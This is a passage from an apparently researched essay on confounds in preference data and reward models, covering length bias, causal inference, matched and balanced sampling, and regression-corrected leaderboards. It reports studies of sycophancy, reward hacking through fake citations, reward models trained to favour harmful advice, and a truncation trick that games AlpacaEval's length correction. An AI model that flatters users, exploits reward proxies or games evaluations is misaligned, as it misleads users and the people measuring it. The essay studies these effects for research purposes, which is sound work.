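| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched pairs in training, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched cases, and the more elaborate ones do slightly worse than the base model. The harmlessness head has never received a prompt from the other subset, and no architecture can make up for that. The same models score 64% to 68% on matched cases, so the failure shows up only on mismatched test data.

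When mismatched pairs make up 10% of the data, the adversarial model's accuracy rises by 5.4 points, about half of the gain from full randomisation, while the base model's rises by one point. The adversarial penalty might have removed legitimate information about the prompt, but there is no sign of this in its accuracy on matched cases. The bigger limitation is that real data seldom record a judge's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking judges for short reasons, or inferring objectives from their history.

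### Why random assignment is not enough

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, build a training method on random assignment. They work with ratings of single texts instead of pairs, and define the value of a policy as the average rating if random people read random texts from it. Crowdworkers have rated a different mix of texts, so the method multiplies each rating by

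probability of the text under the policy / probability of the text in the experiment.

A text that made up 1% of the experiment but would make up 3% of the policy's output counts three times. Overlap matters here too, because a text that the experiment could never have included has no rating to reweight.

A "doubly robust" version adds a model that predicts ratings, and its estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained the prediction model on ratings with their signs reversed, as an extreme imitation of confounding. A method that relied on predictions alone, as ordinary reward modelling does, got significantly worse, but the doubly robust method improved, which they don't explain. The evidence is limited because they estimated the experiment's probabilities with a language model, so the guarantee of an unbiased estimate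 doesn't strictly apply to these runs. It also depends on GPT-4's judgments of the results, and GPT-4's agreement with people was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though people agreed with one another even less, at 0.17.

The method finds whole texts that cause high ratings. If padding causes readers to rate texts higher, the method will produce padding. Identifying which attribute of a text caused the rating is harder, as *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) shows. In the paper, a latent treatment is a property that researchers can change only by changing the text, which may change other properties too.

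One example concerns the effect of negative campaign advertisements on turnout. Half of the advertisements discuss policy and half do not. Going negative lowers turnout from 40% to 35% in the first group and from 50% to 39% in the second, so the average effect is −8 points. But three quarters of the negative advertisements come from the first group, and two thirds of the non-negative ones come from the second. Turnout therefore averages 36% among people who saw a negative advertisement and 46.7% among the rest, and this difference of −10.7 points overstates the drop. Randomly assigning advertisements to people does not remove this error, because the confounder, whether an advertisement discusses policy, is part of the text.

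The simple comparison is safe if the unmeasured properties are independent of the measured one or have no effect on the outcome. Text has an advantage over other observational data because every confounder of this kind is in the text itself, so a researcher who thinks of one can go back and measure it. Fong and Grimmer did this in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, where statements about past American commitments tended to mention dates. Because they had written many versions of each statement, they could adjust for dates afterwards, and the estimated effect of commitments fell only from 5.2 to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale.

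### Making a score ignore a feature

Instead of estimating the effect of a feature, a developer may want the reward model to ignore it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this precisely. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if feature Z had had the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A score f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

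f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is length, the long sleep answer must score the same as its short counterpart. Ordinary data never contain both versions, so Veitch and colleagues look for patterns that an invariant score would produce in the data we do have. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Suppose readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label, and some common cause links Z to the votes. An invariant score then has the same distribution for every value of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes, the distributions need to match only among texts with the same label.

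Preference labels can be set before or after the text is written. A judge who reads two answers and picks one labels them after they are written. When a developer asks for one poem that follows an instruction and another that ignores it, the label is set before either poem is written.

Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. In one test on product reviews where the label came first, Veitch and colleagues penalised a classifier for differences in the overall distribution, and it became more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives when they wanted it to become less sensitive. Even the right condition is weaker than invariance. For example, a reward model could add a point for length on half of all prompts and subtract one on the other half. Long and short answers could then have the same distribution of scores, even though length affected every score.

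Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied such penalties to reward models, partly because real counterfactuals are hard to write. Their example is turning a response of length 100 into the same response at length 50. In one experiment, they placed the sentence "Yes, you are right" before the chosen response 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained policies and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the sentence. It was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with a penalty on overall differences and 19.8% with a penalty applied separately to chosen and rejected responses. The theory would predict this order, because they had inserted the sentence according to the label. In another test, on film reviews, the model with the separate penalty was much less accurate than the ordinary model.

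In the sycophancy experiment's prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and expresses doubt, so the reply "Yes, you are right" is true. The penalty removed dependence on a stock phrase, but it is less clear that it removed sycophancy.

### Attributes that cannot vary alone

All of these methods assume that one attribute can change while the others stay the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give completeness and brevity as a case where this rarely happens. A complete answer usually takes some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and brief, and the data contain little evidence about how such answers would fare.

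Whether better data collection can separate two correlated attributes depends on why they are correlated. Formal tone goes with professional topics mainly out of habit, and a language model can write a casual answer about a contract if asked, so better data can separate tone from topic. Length is harder to isolate because seven sleep tips take more words than two. An editor can shorten the long answer by dropping tips, which makes it less complete, or by compressing the wording, which may make it harder to read, but no amount of data will supply a version that is shorter and otherwise identical.

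One solution, which Fong and Grimmer allow, is to include the inseparable attribute in the treatment. The comparison then measures the effect of adding both the tips and the words they require. This effect is well defined and is often the one a developer can act on.

Another option is to study only prompts where short and long answers can be equally complete. "What is the capital of Australia?" can be answered completely in one word or in a paragraph, so we can measure the effect of length with completeness fixed. But the effect of length depends on the task, so the result may not carry over to sleep advice. A pooled estimate would hide this, because a fitted model returns a number even for combinations of length and completeness that never occur.

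### What counts as spurious

The word "spurious" has competing definitions. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. In the first, any single feature that predicts the label is suspect. In the second, which is causal, a correlation is spurious if it lacks a direct causal explanation. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are acceptable in each application.

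Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show why the decision matters. They distinguish a feature's probability of necessity, which is how likely changing it is to change the label, from its probability of sufficiency, which is how likely adding it is to produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary for understanding a sentence that contains it, though it doesn't settle the meaning by itself. When Joshi and colleagues removed features like this from a model's internal representation, performance dropped significantly.

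A warning in a medical answer is more like the word "not" in a movie review than like the director's name. For some questions, an answer needs a warning to be good, though adding one isn't enough to make it good. If a developer noticed that warnings predict the label and trained the reward model to ignore them, the model would get worse.

Length can affect a preference label in different ways, even for one question. If the objective is sound advice, and better models happen to write more, length is a confound. If the objective is complete advice, length is partly how a response becomes better, because extra tips take extra words. And if the user is reading on a phone at three in the morning, brevity is part of what the user wants. Suppose the extra tips add two points and the extra reading time subtracts half a point. The effect of completeness is then 2 points if length is held fixed and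 1.5 if length is free to change. Both numbers are correct, and only the stated objective can determine which one the reward model should learn.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assumes that response length is one of the factors that do not causally influence the true reward, and requires the reward to be insensitive to such factors. Average scores should still differ by length unless long and short answers are equally good on average. In the earlier regression, where length had no effect on judges but had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a perfect reward model's scores would also have a correlation of 0.5 with length. Forcing average scores to be the same at every length would discard a quarter of the variation in quality. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that their penalties remove more information than they should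 when a common cause links the feature to the parts of the text that matter.

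## How would a controlled experiment on human preferences be run?

Suppose a developer wants to know how much accuracy and length each affect judges' preferences for sleep advice. Existing preference pairs can't settle this because nobody controlled which answers were long and which were accurate. In an experiment, the researcher writes answers with chosen lengths and levels of accuracy, randomly assigns them to judges, and then asks for labels.

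### From prompts to labels

The researcher samples prompts that the policy will face and assigns them to judges at random, so that people don't just judge answers to their own questions. Each prompt gets four answers: short and accurate, long and accurate, short with one planted error, and long with one planted error. Separate raters check that the versions differ as intended. Each judge then compares two answers side by side and picks one or calls a tie.

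The experimenter should randomize which answer comes first. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) found that expert judges tended to favor the second answer, while two language models tended to favor the first. They showed every pair in both orders so that these position biases would cancel out.

Judges shouldn't know who or what wrote an answer, but leaving out the name may not be enough. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) said they recognised machine-assisted text by its uniform vocabulary and sentence length, its punctuation and its bullet points. Having the same person or model write every version is safer.

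Without a tie option, judges who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses may follow a habit such as picking the longer answer. The researcher should decide in advance how to count ties. With 62 wins, 38 losses and 100 ties, the win rate is 62% if we drop the ties and 56% if we count them as half a win each.

Asking judges for their reasons can show that they misread the question, but it can also change their choices. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected quality scores from two groups, one of which also checked the answers for a list of errors. That group's scores were more closely related to the errors. A cautious researcher would therefore ask for reasons at the end of the session or from a separate group. They also would not assume that people know what influenced their choices.

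The question raters are asked can also affect which replies they prefer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared replies to people seeking advice on well-being. Replies written by people and edited by a model ranked first for best overall, but replies both written and edited by a model ranked first for long-term benefit.

### Crossing the attributes

A design that includes every combination of two or more attributes is called factorial. The smallest has two attributes with two levels each. Suppose each version of the sleep answer competes against the same rival answer, with these invented win rates:

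| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| One error | 25% | 50% | +25 points |
| Effect of accuracy | +35 points | +15 points | |

The effect of length depends on accuracy. This dependence is called an interaction, and its size here is 5 − 25 = −20 points. Judges may overlook the error more often in a long answer. If so, a developer who wanted labels that reflect accuracy would do better to collect them on short answers. An experiment that varied only the length of accurate answers would have found an effect of 5 points and missed the interaction.

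If half of the answers are accurate, the average effect of length is 15 points. If 90% are accurate, it is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 points. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call this the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute switches, averaged over a stated distribution of all the other attributes, including those of the competing option. Because the choice of distribution can change this average, they ask researchers to report and justify it.

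Conjoint analysis extends the idea to many attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight attributes, such as age, religion and income, which allowed 186,624 profiles. Their 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs, which was enough because a computer had drawn each attribute independently and at random. The simple difference in average ratings or win rates between candidates with and without military service therefore estimated the effect of service. The method doesn't require a theory of how people weigh the attributes.

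The design requires that a choice doesn't depend on earlier pairs or on which profile comes first. Researchers can check both, for example by comparing each person's first choice with later ones. Some combinations of attributes make no sense, so in a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out doctors without a college education. The estimated effects therefore cover only possible profiles.

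### How many choices are enough

Suppose 100 judges each compare an original answer with an edited version, each on a different prompt, and 62 prefer the edited one. If the edit made no difference, the choices would behave like coin flips, and the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The observed win rate of 62% is 12 points, or 2.4 standard errors, above 50%. Chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 2% of the time.

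So the edit probably has an effect, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval is 62% ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or roughly 10 points either way, so the true rate could be 53% or 71%.

Smaller effects need many more pairs. To have an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a true win rate p at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

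independent choices.

| True win rate | Choices needed |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many choices as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the estimate combines four win rates, each from a quarter of the data. In the invented example, about 320 choices would be enough to detect the 15-point average effect of length, but the 20-point interaction would need about 710.

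These figures assume that the choices are independent. If five judges see the same pair, their choices tend to agree because they are reacting to the same texts. With m pairs, k judges per pair and a correlation c between two judges' choices on a pair, the data are worth about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent choices. For 100 pairs, five judges each and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 choices are worth 227. Even with unlimited judges, the same 100 pairs would never be worth more than 333. For estimating an average effect, 500 different pairs with one judge each are better.

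Repeated judgments can also show whether a 62% win rate comes from a mild preference on every prompt or from strong preferences in opposite directions on different prompts. They also make each pair's label more reliable. In *ATune* (2026), a study of photo retouching with at least five answers per pair, a single rater matched the majority of the others only 67.3% of the time. The study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling both raters and photographs, which allows for correlation among answers from the same rater or about the same photograph.

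The same problem arises when one judge makes many choices. If one person made all 100 choices, the 62% would describe only that person's taste. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore recommend standard errors that allow for correlation among each judge's choices.

### What experiments on people have found

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the tone of answers from five language models. The four instructions asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, an authoritative tone, simple language or complex language. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of crowd workers scored quality, marked errors and rated tone. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves, as "experts". The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error.

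| Instruction | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the experts found the most errors there. If the same workers gave preference labels, they would presumably favor the assertive tone partly because it hid mistakes.

But the instruction changed more than tone, as cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Of these answers, 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the table, so its rows no longer cover the same prompts, though they report similar conclusions with refusals included. The two attributes were also linked, since raters found simple answers less assertive. The experts' figures are based on about 60 answers per instruction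 or fewer, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but the widening gap between crowd and experts is better supported.

Wu and Aji put errors into answers deliberately. For each of 40 general questions, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer, three with factual errors of increasing severity, and two with language errors. It wrote each of these six at about 100 words and again at about 50, which made twelve answers per question. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with postgraduate degrees judged a sample of 200.

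The results are Elo ratings, a rescaled form of the Bradley-Terry model. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The crowd rated long answers with several major errors at 1025 and short correct answers at 970, so the erroneous answer would win 58% of the time. Experts rated the same two versions at 892 and 1029, so the correct answer would win 69% of the time. Asking the crowd only about accuracy didn't help, as they rated short answers with major errors (955) almost the same as those without (963).

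For experts, length added 133 points to a correct answer and 60 to one with major errors. This interaction is the reverse of the one in the invented example, but each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, too few to establish it. The texts also differed in more than accuracy and length. When the question was how to deal with stress, the correct answer recommended exercise and sleep, while the one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing, so judges could reject it as silly without checking a fact.

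*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides a cleaner test of length by varying how long a model's explanation for its answer was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that length raises confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, at least when people rate one answer at a time.

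Experiments can also correct an impression from ordinary votes. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), which suggests that users count citations without checking them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) varied the citations and found that people trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones, and trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because a random citation is easier to spot than a tangentially related one, and the first study measured preference while the second measured trust.

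Newer work focuses on sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran two factorial experiments in which people imagined themselves in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply. One experiment, with 804 people, crossed sycophantic content with a warm or neutral style. The other, with 801, crossed it with whether the reply was attributed to a person or an AI. People rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, and those who read them felt 62% more in the right in the first experiment and 43% more in the second. Neither style nor stated source had a detectable effect on that feeling. Both samples were large, but the experiments used only four disputes, so we know much less about how the effect varies with the text.

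Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to chat with one of four versions of the same model. The version told to put accuracy before agreement kept to the truth under pressure in 81.9% of test cases, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying. Those lower ratings may reflect its manner more than its accuracy, because the instruction changed both what the model conceded and how it disagreed. Explicitly sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the unmodified model, but with roughly 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

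Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan for an experiment that could show whether judges like a wrong answer or simply don't know it is wrong, which none of the earlier designs can do. Each of 800 participants answers multiple-choice questions and rates 30 AI replies. A computer randomly makes each reply correct or incorrect, and makes it agree or disagree with the participant's answer. Half of the participants learn the right answer before they rate the reply and half afterwards. If agreeable wrong replies score well only among participants who learn the answer afterwards, better-informed judges would fix the labels. If they score well in both groups, people want agreement for its own sake. The plan also draws the wording at random from ten templates, so that an effect of style isn't mistaken for an effect of correctness.

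### What control costs

Crowd labels are fairly cheap. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair for quality scores, so 780 pairs would cost £234 before fees. Experts cost more, and Wu and Aji's needed about two minutes per comparison, which would come to 26 hours for 780. Much of the remaining work is preparing and checking the texts. Wu and Aji had to review all 480 answers by hand, and it is easier to verify a factual error than to verify that two answers are equally complete.

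Tight control can also make the task artificial. If two answers match word for word except that one has lists, the judge will notice the lists, guess what the study is about and perhaps form an opinion they wouldn't otherwise have. One remedy is to show each person only one version, as Cheng and colleagues did. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the sycophantic replies and the others as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the manipulation. With this design, however, differences between people no longer cancel out.

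A conjoint design also hides the study's purpose, by varying several attributes at once. Hainmueller and colleagues add that this gives respondents several reasons for any choice, which may make them less anxious to give the respectable answer. But the percentages from the two designs aren't directly comparable. Suppose a list adds one point to an answer's Bradley-Terry score. It then raises the answer's win rate from 50% to 73% against an otherwise equal rival, but from 5% to 12% against a rival that was three points better. The judges' taste for lists is the same in both cases, so researchers should convert win rates to log-odds before comparing the designs.

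## Can confounds be removed by choosing which responses to compare?

Matched sampling avoids most of the work of writing and checking controlled versions, because the researcher selects from ordinary answers a model has already written.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether judges prefer sleep answers with lists when length is held fixed. The developer would:

1. Draw many responses to each prompt from one model, say 16.
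2. Measure the target attribute and the features to control. Here a program can count list items and words.
3. Pair each response that has a list with one that has none, and keep the pair only if the lengths agree within a tolerance, such as 10 words.
4. Compare the two groups on every measured feature, including those not used for matching. If they still differ, tighten the tolerance or draw more responses.
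5. Send the surviving pairs to judges.

Labels come last because a researcher who has seen them can drift, without meaning to, toward the tolerance that gives the expected answer.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models pick up on who wrote a response, so using one model for both responses removes a large confound. Matching on length alone doesn't remove it. If a strong model usually writes 400 words and a weak one 150, a pair matched at 250 words compares an unusually short answer from the strong model with an unusually long one from the weak model, and the answers still differ in all the other ways the two models do. Confounds can remain even with one model, since its answers with lists may be better organised than its answers without.

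The matching algorithm affects how many responses can be used. Suppose two answers with lists have 100 and 110 words, and two without have 109 and 120. A greedy algorithm takes the closest pair first (110 and 109), which leaves 100 and 120 too far apart to use. An algorithm that considers all the pairings at once would match 100 with 109 and 110 with 120, and keep both pairs.

Exact matching is feasible for features that take only a few values, such as the number of headings. Length usually needs a tolerance, which may work better as a percentage than as a fixed number of words. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) points out, answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens are not.

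Each added feature leaves fewer matching pairs. Eight answers with lists and eight without give 64 possible pairs. If a fifth of pairs agree on any one feature, and the features are independent, then on average about 13 pairs agree on one feature, 2.6 on two, and 0.5 on three. A common shortcut is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which here is the predicted probability that a response has a list given its other features. But a long answer without headings and a short one with headings can have the same score. King and Nielsen, in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (2019), showed that discarding more and more data to match on this score can make the groups less alike.

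### Matching and balancing teach different things

Matching responses on length removes a false signal from the data, but it does not train a reward model to ignore length, because that requires comparisons between responses of different lengths.

A simple example is a reward model that scores a response as its quality plus b points per 100 words. In every training pair, the chosen response is one point better in quality, and the two responses are either equal in length or 100 words apart. The chosen response's score minus the rejected one's is then 1 + b if the chosen response is longer, 1 − b if it is shorter, and 1 if the lengths match. The table gives the average Bradley-Terry loss for three data sets.

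| Slope on length (b) | Skewed: longer response wins 75% | Balanced: longer response wins 50% | Matched: equal lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.338 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.410 | 0.313 |

On the skewed data, the loss is lowest at a slope of about 0.75, so training teaches the model a preference for length that is unrelated to quality. On the balanced data, the loss is lowest at zero, because favouring length raises the loss on pairs where the shorter response wins by more than it lowers the loss on the others. On the matched data, every slope gives the same loss, so training gives a model that starts with a slope of 0.5 no signal to change it.

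Reward models often start with a nonzero slope on length, since they can inherit preferences from the language model they are built on. In a real network, the slope might drift as training changes parameters that also serve other purposes, but matched pairs wouldn't push it toward zero. The remaining slope is harmless while all responses have the same length, but it matters once a policy can raise its reward by writing more.

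Matched pairs work well for measurement because length can't explain the judges' choices, but balanced pairs are better for training a model not to favor responses for their length.

### Balancing before or after the labels

A researcher can balance length before anyone labels the pairs, for example by randomly choosing which response the model should make long. Researchers usually wait for the labels and then drop pairs in which the longer response won, until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Choosing data based on the labels introduces another distortion.

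Suppose judges ignore length, but longer responses are often better and win 600 of 1,000 pairs. Balancing the data means dropping 200 of those 600 pairs at random, so that longer and shorter responses each win 400. This also removes a third of the longer response's wins in pairs where the two responses were equally good, which lowers its win rate in those pairs from 50% to 40%. A reward model that detected quality well would therefore learn a small penalty on length, and only a model that couldn't detect quality at all would learn no length preference.

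Reweighting keeps all 1,000 pairs but counts each win for the longer response as two thirds of a pair. The weighted data carry about as much information as 960 ordinary pairs, compared with the 800 left after dropping, but the distortion is the same. Reweighting can't help if the shorter response never wins, because there are then no such wins to give more weight.

### Experiments with balanced lengths

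Singhal and colleagues balanced their three data sets by dropping pairs after labelling. They grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and made opposite groups the same size. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the counts matched.

The technical questions gave the best result. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. A policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for its starting model, and still beat the policy trained on the ordinary reward model in 57% of comparisons. On the dialogues, where balancing hardly reduced the correlation, the policy trained on the balanced reward model won only 44%. On the web questions, the correlation also ended slightly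 negative, at −0.13. Dropping pairs by label would produce such negative values, but they are small enough to have other causes.

Lost data probably explains little of the fall in accuracy to near chance. The longer response had won 55.7% of the web pairs, so balancing them required dropping only about 11%, or somewhat more because each step had to be balanced separately. But if the test pairs kept the original skew, removing the reward model's preference for length could explain some of the fall, because picking the longer response would be right 55.7% of the time.

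To find out why the bias survived on the dialogues, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. The models stayed nearly undecided on most pairs. When they were confident, they mostly favored the longer response, even when it was the wrong choice. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training is dominated by a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response wins. If so, balancing the totals would not stop a model from learning mainly from those pairs.

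Later methods combine balancing with a direct penalty on length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) samples length-balanced training pairs and adds a length term to the reward model's loss. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a policy trained with DPO scores its own answers to produce new pairs. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, but 21 characters shorter after a length penalty was added to the score. Even with an average gap near zero, longer answers could win too often on advice and too rarely on code.

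Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether these methods removed a confound. A reward model that always scored longer responses higher would be right on every pair where the chosen response is longer and wrong on every pair where it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes a harder test, in which the right response is concise and the wrong one is verbose. Policies trained with reward models that did well on this test gained more when an evaluation controlled for length.

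### Tolerance and overlap in a study of citations

A matching tolerance can look strict and still leave the confound in place. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether a judge that never checks sources would favour models trained to follow instructions and please users. The judge was a logistic regression on four features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one family of models, then gave it 3,600 pairs of answers from another. Each pair had one answer from the final, trained version of a model and one from its base version, which had only learned to continue text.

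| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Judge prefers the trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,600 | 85.8% |
| Citation counts within one of each other | 2,283 | 78.8% |
| Citation counts equal | 904 | 51.6% |

The percentages are preference rates, with ties counted as half, not measures of accuracy. Naboulsi registered the tolerance of one citation before collecting the data. The base version averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the trained version 1.31, so the most common contrast was between no citations and one or two. The tolerance removed the large gaps but kept the contrast between zero and one, which accounted for much of the preference.

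Naboulsi added the exact match after noticing this. It left 904 pairs, and the judge called 856 of them ties. The judge preferred the trained version in 38 of the other 48 pairs and the base in 10. Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewards the number of citations and that plausible formatting adds almost nothing.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker than it looks. The trained version cited nothing in about 24% of its answers (roughly 850 of 3,600), and the base version hardly ever cited anything. So most of the ties are probably pairs in which neither answer had a citation, and those pairs can't show whether the judge prefers well-formatted citations. The trained version won 79% of the 48 pairs that could show this, which is a clear tilt but very little data. Exact matching removed the confound, but it also removed nearly all the evidence about the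 other features.

A comparison in which the judge should have no preference can reveal whether it has some other bias. Naboulsi compared two intermediate stages of training for this purpose, but citations also increased between those stages, and the judge preferred the later one 64.7% of the time. Among the 1,882 pairs with equal numbers of citations, it preferred the later one 50.35% of the time, so citation count explained essentially all of the preference.

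Singhal and colleagues found the same shortage of overlap when they compared policies within bins of similar length. On two of their data sets, answers from before and after training had few lengths in common, so they repeated the analysis with a policy held closer to its starting model. On the web questions, the share of the reward gain that length did not explain rose from 2% to 15%. Length still explained most of the gain, but the exact share depends on which policy is compared.

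### What a balance table can reveal

A balance table gives the average of each measured feature for the chosen and the rejected responses. Puri and Prakash (2026) published a useful one in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in one field and tested whether the preference spread to others. After training on 1,000 medical pairs with the harmful answer labelled as better, one model preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of 799 new pairs from eight fields, up from zero.

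To show that the result came from the harmful content and not the training procedure, they also trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. This control model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the new pairs.

| Data | Average tokens, chosen / rejected | Average hedging words, chosen / rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful medical pairs | 221 / 235 | 5.76 / 5.85 |
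| Harmful financial pairs | 202 / 223 | 4.40 / 4.53 |
| Politeness control | 139 / 107 | 6.05 / 4.43 |
| Test pairs (harmful / sound) | 174 / 179 | 3.40 / 2.63 |

The table gives reason to doubt that training on politeness itself makes a reward model somewhat tolerant of harm. The polite answers were also 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words, and in 41% of pairs they had an exclamation mark where the other answer had none. The control could have trained the model to prefer hedging, and the harmful test answers hedged more. Consistent with this, the correlation between the model's score gaps and the differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Puri and Prakash say only that hedging may account for the 9.5%. They mention another possible explanation, which the table doesn't cover: the polite answers were vaguer, and the harmful test answers were more reassuring.

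The main result is better supported. In the harmful training sets, the chosen answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones and hedged about as much, so the model could not have learned to prefer them because of their length or hedging. Puri and Prakash achieved this by setting the length and amount of hedging for each batch of answers independently of which answer would be chosen, without dropping any pairs by label.

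Averages in different units are hard to compare, so statisticians usually divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation. It also helps to report how often the chosen response has more of the feature, because a few very long answers can dominate an average.

### Adjusting with regression

Regression keeps every pair and estimates how much the confound contributed. Developers have used it mostly to correct leaderboards. AlpacaEval, for instance, is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's preferences with

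P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + length + instruction).

The first term is the model's general advantage, the second depends on the difference in length, and the third allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term levels off, so an extra thousand words make little difference once an answer is much longer than the one it is compared with. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula gives the adjusted win rate. If a model's total is 0.8 and length contributes 0.5 of it, a raw win rate of 69% becomes 57%.

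The correction made the test harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model itself for concise or detailed answers, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this increase is borderline (p = 0.07).

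A cruder form of matching averages the win rates from cases where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and cases where it was shorter. Truncating nearly all of a model's answers, except good ones of about the baseline's length, raised this score by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups then contained only a few hand-picked answers. Regression was also vulnerable to truncation. It adjusted a win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%, because it attributed the truncated answers' failure to their length and predicted that they would have done well at full length. Limiting the size of the length term lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

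The attack exploits a lack of overlap, which can also arise by accident. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has given both short and long answers. One model trained in that study wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than its starting model's, so its corrected score may have been an extrapolation. Matching would have made the problem obvious, because few pairs would have remained.

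LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, similarly adjusted human votes by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. The coefficients are on a common scale, but each depends on which other variables the regression includes.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
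| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The apparent effect of lists shrinks by almost three quarters once length is controlled for, because answers with lists tend to be longer. With both sets of controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

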